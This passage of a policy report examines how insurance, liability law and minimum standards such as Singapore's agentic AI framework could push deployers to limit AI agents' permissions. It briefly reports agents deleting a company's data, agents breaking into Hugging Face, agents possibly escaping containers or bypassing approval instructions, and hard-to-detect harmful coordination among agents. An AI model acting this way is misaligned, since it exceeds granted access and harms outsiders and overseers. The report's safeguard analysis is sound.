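But the insurer has to know which deployers have the controls. If it can't tell, it charges them all the same, and a fully insured deployer gains nothing by adopting them. If it offers a partial discount, the controls pay for themselves when

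d × P > c

where P is the premium without the controls, d is the discount and c is their yearly cost. Here the discount must exceed 24%. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and nuclear insurers up to about 40%. A 25% discount would save this deployer $3,125, which is barely enough. A 10% discount would save $1,250, and the deployer would keep the broad access.

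A small discount is sometimes correct. If the same incident would cost a tiny business only $20,000, the whole premium would be $1,250, so no discount could cover the $3,000 cost of the controls. But the controls would prevent only $800 of expected loss a year, so they are not worth that much to anyone. The discount is too small when the insurer cannot verify the controls, or when the agent harms people whom the deployer has no legal duty to compensate, because the policy does not cover that harm.

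Several proposals would make premiums depend on permissions. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) bases prices on an agent's autonomy and the authority its deployer delegates to it. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes pricing the risk of each task for each customer from a record of the agent's actions. Trout and colleagues want insurers to ask whether an agent only recommends actions or also carries them out, how its access is configured, and whether the staff in charge know practices such as Meta's Rule of Two. A Claude Code user can switch to bypass mode in seconds, so a yearly questionnaire would not be enough. Trout and colleagues therefore suggest that cloud platforms and model developers supply insurers with continuous data, such as which tools an agent calls and how often it stops for a person's approval.

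### Policies that never mention AI

Few insurers price agents in this way yet. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in "silent" cover, meaning policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that most of this exposure is in cyber, general liability, technology and directors' policies. An insurer that never asks about agents cannot charge careless deployers more, so the discount in the example is currently zero for most deployers.

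The estimate comes from a company that would gain if insurers acted on it. Trout and several co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up launched to insure, audit and certify agents (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). The other co-authors include researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, insurers and universities, though according to the report, being listed does not mean endorsing every claim. *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (PYMNTS) reports that some people in the industry called the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani replied that large companies had held back from using AI because of the legal risk.

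Insurers clearly know little about their customers' agents, though the critics may be right about the size of the danger. A 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 people in the London insurance market found that most answers rested on opinion and that insurers collected little data on AI use. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites this survey and names the lack of information as one of the main reasons AI is hard to insure.

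### The exclusions of January 2026

Insurers can end silent cover by pricing AI or by excluding it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for American policies, introduced three exclusions for general liability insurance. Carrier Management (2026) summarises them:

| Form | What an insurer can exclude when generative AI causes it |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
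| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in the part of a policy that covers products and completed work |

The forms are optional. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* says they define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content such as text, images or code. This definition applies to both a program that drafts adverts and an agent with administrator privileges, so the exclusions don't reward a deployer for narrowing the agent's access.

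CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of insurers' requests by April. Approval lets insurers use an exclusion but doesn't require them to, and AIG, for example, said it had no plans to use its own. In July, neither Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, nor one of the people who wrote the ISO forms could tell Carrier Management how many insurers had adopted them. McMullin expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would charge extra for AI instead, because broad exclusions make a policy less attractive.

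These forms would probably not have affected a claim like PocketOS's, because insurers had already removed many digital losses from general liability policies. The insurer W.R. Berkley's exclusion for directors', professional and fiduciary policies is broader and applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. On 10 July ISO's parent company, Verisk, confirmed that ISO was drafting exclusions specifically for agents.

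### Separate AI policies

A few companies sell insurance that explicitly covers AI. Armilla insures against false output, poor performance and regulatory violations for up to $25 million per customer. AIUC offers up to $50 million. Munich Re pays if an AI system performs below a level agreed in advance. In January, Testudo launched a policy for lawsuits over generative AI, and in June the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products.

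Prices for these policies are harder to find than coverage limits. Trout and colleagues call the policies expensive, in short supply and often narrow. CSIS cites a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, in which more than two-thirds of 600 corporate insurance buyers said they would pay at least 10% more for cover that explicitly includes generative AI.

### What AIUC-1 requires

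AIUC ties its insurance to a standard called AIUC-1. Control B006 of the standard requires safeguards that restrict an agent's access and actions to those "consistent with operational context and declared objectives", in the text given by LatticeFlow AI. According to MCP Shield, the version for the second quarter of 2026 also calls for agents to have verifiable identities and scoped permissions, and covers the authorisation and logging of tool calls.

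Control B006 is close to least privilege, but what it allows depends on the purpose the company declares for its agent. If the shop said its agent was for fixing faulty invoices, an auditor could object to a key that opens every database. If it said the agent was for managing all the company's systems, the same key might pass.

To get a certificate, a company first fixes any gaps that AIUC identifies. AIUC then tests the agent for problems such as prompt injection and unsafe tool calls, and an audit follows, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, became eligible for insurance through a certificate that required more than 5,000 simulated attacks and other tests, AiNews reports. *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, a favourable profile from whyyoushouldjoin, says that safer systems get better terms, while companies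 with riskier systems must fix the problems before AIUC will insure them. Companies renew the certificate every year, and their agents undergo new technical tests at least every quarter.

This comes closer to the worked example than anything else on the market, but AIUC has a conflict of interest because it writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. An insurer that pays for every bad certificate has a strong reason to test strictly, but Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that AIUC's stake is commission on a partner insurer's business. Some of that commission is contingent, which usually means it depends on how profitable the policies are. AIUC therefore has some reason to avoid bad risks, but less than the partner that pays the claims. A product's certificate also provides little information about a customer who later connects the product to more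 tools.

### The eight-part proposal

Trout and colleagues want insurers to build eight things together, several of which no single company would pay for alone.

| Part | What they propose |
|---|---|
| Incident data | Insurers pool records of losses and near misses in a common format |
| Catastrophe modelling | Specialists estimate losses that could hit many customers at once |
| Standards | Standards bodies set detailed requirements that auditors can check |
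| Contracts | Policies state clearly which AI losses they cover |
| Choosing customers | Insurers test agents and question the people responsible for them |
| Pricing | Premiums reflect test results, the amount of AI use and the safeguards |
| Monitoring | Insurers keep testing agents and help customers fix weaknesses |
| Incidents and claims | Specialists contain the damage and investigate the cause |

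The pricing part tries to use tests to make up for missing claims records. Ordinary performance tests would estimate how often an agent fails, and deliberate attacks would show how much damage a failure could do. An agent that testers can't trick into moving money, for example, is less likely to cause a very large claim. These tests examine the current system, while past claims may concern models that nobody uses any more.

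Competition is the greatest obstacle. An insurer with good data on a new risk can undercut its rivals, so it has little reason to share that data. Insurers competing for customers also tend to drop their security requirements. Trout and colleagues want reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, to demand minimum controls from all of them. They think that with this coordination, insurers could offer billions of dollars in cover by 2030. That would be fast compared with cyber insurance, which CSIS estimates took about 20 years to mature.

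### One model, thousands of claims

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose 1,000 companies each have an independent 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and has a less than 0.2% chance of paying more than $20 million. Now suppose all the companies use the same model and the losses come from a single defect in it, which has a 1% chance of appearing each year. The expected cost is still $10 million, but in a year when the defect appears, the insurer owes $1 billion.

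This concern is realistic because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together supply over 80% of the models that businesses use through programming interfaces. Many developers keep a second supplier's model as a backup, which helps if a service goes offline but not if an agent has already deleted data.

For now, insurers limit their risk by capping payouts and excluding failures of the underlying model. Trout and colleagues accept this as a starting point, but want insurers to record which customers depend on which models and to estimate the losses in a once-in-a-century year. They also propose "circuit breakers" that would slow or isolate large groups of agents behaving abnormally. They expect private insurers to provide almost no cover for disasters costing more than $50 billion. They suggest covering these through a mutual insurer owned by the AI developers, bonds that pay out after a catastrophe,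 and government support.

Excluding model failures could work well for permissions, because the policy would then cover mainly what the deployer controls. But model failures are hard to separate from the deployer's carelessness. After a deletion like the one at PocketOS, an insurer could blame the model and refuse the claim, while the company could reply that the loss came from its own carelessness with the token, which the policy covered. Trout and colleagues suggest that investigators rerun the prompts on the model without the deployer's software. That requires detailed logs, which careless deployers are probably the least likely to keep.

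### Has insurance made other technologies safer?

The usual example of insurers improving safety is Underwriters Laboratories, which American property insurers founded in 1894 because electrical equipment was causing fires. It tested products and certified the safe ones. Insurers and shops came to expect its mark, and building codes later referred to its standards. In 1996 Underwriters Laboratories issued a standard for a device that cuts the power when a faulty wire produces sparks, and the American electrical code required the device from 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Trout and colleagues present this decline as evidence that such standards save lives, but the figures don't separate the device's effect from other improvements in homes and wiring.

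Boiler insurers relied more directly on inspection. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to examine the boilers it insured. For industrial machinery more generally, Trout credits insurers' inspectors and safety engineers with helping to halve the rate of worker injuries between 1926 and 1945. The law also contributed, since by then it had made employers responsible for injuries and required them to insure.

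Discounts have also accompanied safer practice in medicine. American insurers and anaesthetists began pooling malpractice claims to learn what went wrong, and insurers cut premiums by 15–25% for doctors who adopted the resulting advice. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though better equipment and training must also have contributed. Deployers of AI agents lack this kind of shared learning about what goes wrong.

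Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, and the evidence on it is mixed. According to CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that it had largely failed to improve security. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have financed more attacks. Trout, who is more optimistic, adds that insurers' lawyers sometimes stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

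Insurers did eventually agree to require some basic controls, such as a second login step. Trout and colleagues also cite a German survey in which insured businesses' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. However, businesses that buy insurance may be more careful to begin with, and insurers turn away some of the worst, which improves the insurers' results without making the rejected businesses safer.

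Their other evidence is that the best-performing quarter of cyber insurers paid out a much smaller share of their premiums than the market average. But sorting insurers by results guarantees a gap between the best and the average, even if luck explains all of it. The gap between the best and worst quarters widened from 53 to 74 percentage points when ransomware attacks surged in 2020. Better security advice could explain that, but so could larger random losses.

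Inspectors could examine a boiler, but cyber insurers mostly relied on what customers told them. Agents' permissions fall between these two cases because an insurer could easily check only some of them. A cloud platform can list exactly what a credential allows, so an insurer with access to that list could easily check what a customer says about the credential. A forgotten key in a file on somebody's laptop would be harder to find.

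### Deployers who buy no cover

The main objection is that the least careful deployers won't buy insurance. Accurate pricing may drive them away. The deployer in the worked example who believes the risk is 1% would consider $2,500 a fair premium, and would probably refuse to pay $12,500. Flat premiums have the opposite problem, because they overcharge careful deployers and attract those who know they are risky. Deployers who couldn't afford to pay for the harm they cause have even less reason to insure against it.

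Other people can make insurance a condition of doing business. CSIS notes that companies routinely refuse suppliers who cannot prove they have the necessary cover. The rental firms that lost their bookings could have required PocketOS to have insurance. Lenders have similar power. Many bank loans required terrorism insurance, so major building projects stopped when insurers withdrew it after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Laws can require insurance for people who have neither lenders nor business customers. Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927, and every other American state except New Hampshire eventually followed.

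Most current proposals for compulsory AI insurance apply to the companies that develop the models. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that compulsory insurance would put insurers' own money behind their judgements of risk. But being insured does not guarantee that a company will be careful. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Nine months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

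It would be much harder to require insurance from someone who runs OpenClaw in full mode at home. Police can use a car's number plate to check whether it is insured, but there is no register of privately run agents. An email provider or payment company could ask for proof of cover before giving an agent access, but the user might log in as a person and let the agent use the account. An insurer would also have to be willing to sell very small policies, and for many hobbyists, checking the agent's settings would cost more than the premium.

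## Liability: who pays when an agent causes harm

An insurer charges for harm to outsiders only if the deployer would legally have to compensate them. With or without insurance, liability law determines how much of that harm the deployer pays for.

### Losses that fall on other people

Suppose an incident has probability p and would cost the deployer L. A deployer that considers only its own money will pay for a precaution if it costs less than the resulting fall in pL. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* gives the total expected loss, including outsiders' losses, as (1 + e)pL. If e is 1.5, outsiders lose $1.50 for every dollar the deployer loses.

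Suppose an agent earns its deployer $7,000 a year. With broad access, it has a 4% chance each year of causing an incident that costs the deployer $100,000 and outsiders $150,000. Narrower credentials and required approvals would cut that chance to 1% and cost the deployer $5,000 a year. The deployer does not adopt them because they would reduce its own expected losses by only $3,000 a year. It should adopt them, because they would reduce the combined expected losses of the deployer and outsiders by $7,500 a year.

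Without the controls, the deployer gains $3,000 a year after its own expected losses, while outsiders lose an expected $6,000. Even with the controls, the agent would do slightly more harm than good, because the $7,000 it earns is less than the $5,000 cost of the controls plus the remaining $2,500 of expected losses. An agent that earned $9,000 would be worth running, but only with the controls.

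*The Security Cost of Intelligence* models a firm that chooses both how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. In its illustration for financial services, the firm would choose a deployment level of 4 on the model's scale if breaches cost nothing, and 1.84 if it counted only its own losses. The same formulas give 0.53 if it also had to count outsiders' losses. Concern for its own losses therefore cuts the firm's deployment by more than half, but it still deploys more than three times as much as it should.

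A regulator who could limit deployment but not change the firm's security spending would have to set the limit at 0.26. If the firm had to pay for outsiders' losses, deployment could be higher because the firm would also spend more than twice as much on security per unit of deployment. The value of e is assumed, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

### Negligence and strict liability

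Under negligence, a deployer pays for harm to others only if it failed to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Under strict liability, the deployer pays no matter how careful it was. The table applies both rules to the agent that earns $7,000.

| Rule | What the deployer does | Deployer's expected gain | Expected gain for everyone |
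|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Runs the agent with broad access | $3,000 | −$3,000 |
| Negligence | Runs it with the controls | $1,000 | −$500 |
| Strict liability | Does not run it | $0 | $0 |

The controls meet Hand's test for reasonable care, so under a negligence rule, a deployer who adopts them owes outsiders nothing if an incident happens anyway. The deployer therefore still runs the agent. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) makes the general point that a negligence rule can produce the right amount of care but too much of the risky activity, because careful people do not pay for the harm that remains. For agents, negligence mainly limits what each one may access, while strict liability also limits how many are deployed.

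A court applying negligence also has to decide which permissions were reasonable. A log can show that a credential covered a whole cloud account, but it rarely shows whether the person who clicked "approve" had read the prompt. Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to judge the permissions, and that decision is left to the deployer, who knows the work best. But strict liability can discourage the use of worthwhile agents if some of their benefits go to outsiders. It can also make victims less careful, although courts can reduce an award if the victim was careless too. Victims' precautions can limit the harm. After the PocketOS deletion, for example, rental firms rebuilt some bookings from their own records.

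### The European Union's product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, following the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, which moved the start forward by a day.

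An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires or than people are entitled to expect, taking into account its foreseeable uses. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect if one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, so the supplier of a defective agent would not owe less because someone else had planted a malicious instruction.

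However, the directive covers a narrow range of harm. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that it concerns damage to natural persons, not companies. It covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for work, but not purely financial losses. A person whose agent erased family photographs could claim the cost of recovering them, but the directive would not have helped Hugging Face or the rental firms that lost their bookings.

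Older products stay under the previous rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). Coding agents change so often that they may not stay exempt for long.

The directive also does little about careless deployers. A deployer takes on a manufacturer's liability only if it substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Choosing a permissive mode that the supplier offers probably would not count as a substantial modification, because the supplier foresaw that use.

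In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have gone further by helping people sue anyone whose fault led an AI system to harm them, including deployers. If a victim proved that a deployer had broken a relevant duty of care, a court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against deployers therefore still depend on each country's rules, and victims usually have to prove both that the deployer was careless and that this caused the harm.

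### Blaming the agent

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law does not create strict liability. A deployer can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else shared the fault. After a deletion like PocketOS's, for example, the deployer could argue that the hosting company was partly at fault.

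A Canadian tribunal had reached a similar conclusion without a special law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about discounts for bereaved relatives. The chatbot answered that a customer could apply for one after buying a ticket, but the airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

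The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only supplied information. But the reasoning extends easily to an agent that acts on a company's behalf. A company that is responsible for what its software tells customers would find it hard to deny responsibility for what that software does to their accounts.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A user may allow an agent to do something that a website forbids. The assistant in Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise this, and Perplexity declined to make the assistant identify itself. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking.

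Amazon had a strong precedent for its case against Perplexity. In a 2016 case described in Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Facebook could revoke another company's access even though users had shared their passwords with that company. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney accepted a similar argument and barred Perplexity's Comet assistant from Amazon. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* reports that Chesney found Perplexity had the user's permission but lacked "authorization by Amazon".

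On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the judges treated the assistant as "a tool, not a person". They concluded that, on the facts before them, the user rather than Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers. They also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. But they did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, such as negligence law, and they noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service.

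The court left that ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it.

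So far, a user's permission has been enough to protect Perplexity from an anti-hacking injunction. That permission does not oblige a website to admit the agent, and the case has not reached a final judgment. The ruling also moves responsibility towards users. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that Amazon's conditions on agents already apply to customers who deploy them, not to companies like Perplexity. In comments on McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue those customers. Suing thousands of shoppers for small sums would make little sense, so Amazon's main practical remedy against them is to block their agents.

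### Three proposals

Legal scholars disagree about who should pay when nobody intended what an agent did.

Some scholars would apply agency law, which governs people who act for others. An employer generally pays for harm that employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, even if the employer hired and supervised them carefully. Lior (2020) applies this rule to AI in *AI Entities as AI Agents*. The rule's main attraction is that whoever benefits from the agent's work and decides what it may do also pays for its mistakes. Courts would not need to treat the agent as a legal person. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* that courts can judge an AI's conduct by objective standards, without asking what it intended.

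The analogy between AI agents and employees is weakest when an agent strays far from its task. Employers are often not liable when an employee was pursuing their own purpose. If courts applied that exception to AI agents, a deployer might owe nothing when an agent doing health research broke into a government portal. Outsiders most need protection in such cases. Kolt (2025) adds in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives and monitoring, may not work for software that acts very fast and makes decisions that are hard to interpret.

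Strict liability for deployers would avoid arguments about an agent's purpose. In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed it for operators of high-risk AI systems, with compulsory insurance and compensation capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some financial losses. Victims cannot easily inspect an agent's credentials or logs, so they could claim much more easily if they did not have to prove fault. The caps would make the risk easier to insure, but deployers would have no reason to prevent losses above them.

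*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) addresses losses too large for anyone to pay. It proposes that courts award extra damages in smaller cases that reveal a risk of catastrophe, so that companies pay part of the cost in advance. This is a sensible way to make companies account for harm that no court could compensate afterwards, but judges would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

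A third proposal divides liability between deployers and developers. In 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission recommended strict liability for whoever has more control over the risk, which might be the deployer or a company that keeps updating and running the underlying system. If several companies supplied parts of one system and a victim could show that some part had caused the harm, but not which one, all of them could be liable. This rule suits agents well, because a victim may see only that a database is gone, without being able to tell whether the model, the framework or a credential was at fault.

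### Deployers whom liability does not reach

Strict liability works in the earlier example only if the deployer can pay the $150,000. If it could pay outsiders no more than $60,000, the controls would save it $4,800 a year, less than the $5,000 they cost, and running the agent with broad access would still earn it an expected $600. A deployer that could pay in full would not run this agent at all. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell showed that people who cannot pay for all the harm they cause take too little care.

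Negligence works better here because a deployer that adopts the controls has no liability. The deployer would save $3,000 of its own expected losses and $2,400 that it might otherwise owe outsiders, which together exceed the cost of the controls. But if it had less than $50,000 available to pay outsiders, neither rule would give it enough financial reason to adopt them. Compulsory insurance could make more money available for compensation, if insurers would sell it.

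Liability deters deployers less when victims can't identify them, much as it does when deployers can't pay. Hugging Face detected the July attack without knowing whose agents were responsible, and a hobbyist's agent on a rented server might be harder to trace. If victims could identify the deployer in only one case out of four, even a wealthy deployer in the example would keep broad access under either rule. Courts could multiply damages by four to compensate, but that would work only on deployers who can pay. It would help more if services required agents to have traceable identities.

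When several deployers contribute to the same harm, victims may not be able to prove who caused it. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that agents that are safe on their own can combine into an unsafe system, and that harmful coordination may look just like harmless interaction even to someone who can read every message. If so, even with better logs, a court could not always identify the deployer at fault. Responsibility for the Hugging Face attack was easier to assign because the hundreds of agents involved all belonged to OpenAI.

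How the law divides liability for shared harm also affects how much companies care about one another's precautions. Suppose three companies are equally at fault for a loss of $90,000 and one is bankrupt. If each owes only its own share, the victim recovers $60,000. Under joint and several liability, which the EU directive applies to suppliers, the victim can recover everything from the two solvent companies, with each paying $45,000. A solvent company then has a reason to check the permissions of its partners' agents before connecting to them, so some careless deployers would face pressure even if they weren't worth suing. But solvent companies might also refuse to work with small firms that are careful.

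### Making suppliers liable for unsafe defaults

Many deployers never choose their settings, so making them pay for harm may not change much. Suppose 100,000 people use an agent framework, and its default settings give each of them a 0.1% chance a year of causing $20,000 of harm to outsiders. A stricter default that prevented 80% of the expected $2 million in annual harm would save $1.6 million, but only $16 per user. Few people would spend an afternoon reading documentation to save an expected $16. If the supplier were liable for the harm, it would be willing to spend $300,000 on changing the default.

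Supplier liability therefore works best when most users keep the default settings, cannot easily judge the danger, and would lose little from stricter ones. It is less suitable when users deliberately loosen the settings. If suppliers had to pay for those users' accidents, they might remove the looser mode, which would inconvenience people who use it safely in isolated environments and push some reckless users towards software whose makers nobody can sue. It would be reasonable to hold suppliers liable for harm under their default settings and deployers liable for the risk they add by changing them. Courts would need a record of who changed which setting, which suppliers could easily provide.

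Under the European Union's product liability directive, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a contract cannot exclude the manufacturer's liability. If an agent's overly broad default permissions harmed a consumer in a way the directive covers, the supplier could not defend them just by pointing to documentation that told customers to set narrower ones. The manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply a security update that was within its control. Courts have yet to decide whether a permissive default counts as a defect.

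Open-source authors are a harder case. A company can raise its prices to cover the expected cost of claims, but an unpaid author has no revenue to cover them, and the easiest way to avoid them is to stop publishing. The author would then also stop releasing security fixes, while people kept using existing copies. Most hobbyist authors could not pay for the harm caused by their software's default settings anyway, so victims would gain little from holding them liable.

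The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, the company is liable for defects in it. A hosting firm that sold servers with OpenClaw already installed might therefore be liable for the default that lets commands run without approval, and would have a reason to change it before selling them. When someone downloads the free version and runs it at home, there is no such firm to hold liable. If the project supplied the software non-commercially, people harmed by that agent would have no claim against the project under the directive either, and would have to pursue the user under national law.

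## Minimum standards: Singapore's framework, frontier AI laws and default-password bans

Liability applies only after someone has been harmed, and it works only if the victim can find the deployer and the deployer can pay. A minimum standard applies before any harm occurs, regardless of the deployer's wealth. Governments have published detailed advice for people who deploy agents, but following it is voluntary, and most binding AI laws cover few of those people.

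### Singapore's four duties

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* is among the most detailed official guides for organisations that deploy agents. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched it in January 2026 and revised it in May.

The first duty is to assess and limit the risks before an agent starts work. A deployer should consider what data the agent can reach, whether it can change that data or only read it, and whether anyone could undo its mistakes. The agent should then get only the tools and data its task needs. One of IMDA's examples is Dayos, a software company that scored each type of internal IT request by how bad an error would be, whether it could be reversed, and whether a person could realistically check each step. An agent handles the safest 60% of requests alone. For another 30% it proposes a fix that an engineer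 must approve, and it does not handle the remaining 10%, such as changes to permissions. The safest 60% includes password resets and access requests, which seems optimistic because intruders often pose as employees who need them.

The second duty is to keep people accountable. Deployers should decide who is responsible for what, and require approval for irreversible or high-stakes actions. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject a request and how quickly they answer, since very few rejections may mean they approve everything. But a low rejection rate, like the one implied by the 97% approval rate in Claude Code, may also mean that most requests were harmless. If no reviewer can be reached, the system should refuse the action.

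The third duty is to use technical controls, test the agent before launch and monitor it afterwards. The fourth is to tell users what the agent can do, what data it can access and what they are responsible for.

### Isolation, identity and approval

IMDA prefers limits that hold whatever the model does. If an agent should not use a tool, IMDA would rather the deployer block the tool than tell the agent to avoid it. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) applies this approach to software it calls "permissive by default".

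It advises users to run OpenClaw on a cloud machine or a device other than their main computer. A container alone may not be enough, because containers share parts of the underlying system and an agent might escape. The most important controls, such as the off switch, the limits on outgoing connections and the logs, should be kept where the agent cannot change them.

The agent should also have its own accounts and credentials. Under the wider framework, each agent has a unique identity tied to a responsible person or department, and nobody can give an agent more access than they have themselves. For OpenClaw, IMDA also recommends that the agent never receive a real credential. The agent sends a request with a placeholder, and an intermediary fetches the real key from a vault and inserts it. If PocketOS had kept all its Railway tokens this way, its agent would have found no real token to use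 for the deletion, though the intermediary would still have needed a rule to block requests to delete volumes.

IMDA recommends building the approval check into the system itself, because an agent may forget or bypass an instruction to get approval first. It says deployers should test the check by telling the agent to "clean up the folder" and confirming that it stops for approval before deleting anything. They should also test what the agent does when approval is denied.

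This is good advice, but a hobbyist who follows all of it must set up a second machine, a credential vault and a filter for outgoing traffic to run a personal assistant. IMDA acknowledges that OpenClaw needs broad access to be useful, and says users should accept the risk deliberately rather than because they overlooked a default.

### Who follows it

Compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. In May, the member of parliament Sylvia Lim asked what would turn the framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. In its reply, the digital development ministry described the framework as guidance (MDDI, 2026).

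There is little evidence that organisations have adopted the framework. IMDA says more than 60 companies gave feedback on the first version, and the revised version includes case studies from over a dozen organisations. This shows interest among companies willing to describe their precautions in public, which are unlikely to include the least careful. Neither figure shows how many organisations follow the framework or whether those that do have fewer incidents.

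The case studies also show how much the framework leaves to the deployer. The drug company MSD confines agents from outside suppliers to those suppliers' own products by default. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, runs 26 internal agents around the clock and gives the system access to as much information as possible so that it can coordinate teams. It restricts only the agent that talks to outsiders, which answers questions using a specially prepared dataset and receives messages only after employees have screened them. The internal agents' broad access seems hard to reconcile with least privilege, but IMDA presents these agents as an example of technical controls.

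Singapore may move towards firmer rules. In October, Tan's *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (2026) reported that the government was reviewing its safeguards, and CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that it was considering stronger ones for high-risk uses. A week later, IMDA announced a guide to testing agents and an accreditation scheme for companies that test AI, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). Accredited testers would make it easier for insurers and large customers to demand proof of precautions, even if the government never requires it.

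### American standards and joint guidance

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. That month its cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper proposes a project to show how companies could use existing standards such as OAuth to identify agents, limit what they may do, and record on whose behalf they acted. This would help Microsoft's customers, whose audit logs do not distinguish agents from other accounts by default. A concept paper is an early step, and NIST's guidance generally binds only federal agencies and some of their suppliers.

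*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published by six cyber security agencies, gives much the same advice as IMDA on narrow access and expiring permissions, and it is not binding either. If safety depended on the least careful deployer, advice that only careful deployers follow would not make agents safer.

Agreement among governments could still give the advice some legal force in negligence cases. A victim whose data leaked through an administrator's key could point out that Singapore, the United States and Britain had all told organisations not to grant such access. This argument works only against deployers worth suing, but it could gradually turn voluntary guidance into a standard of care.

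### Whom the binding laws reach

American frontier AI laws apply to the developers of the most capable models. The table is based on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) and a Reuters report of December 2026 on the White House Accord.

| Measure | Whom it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
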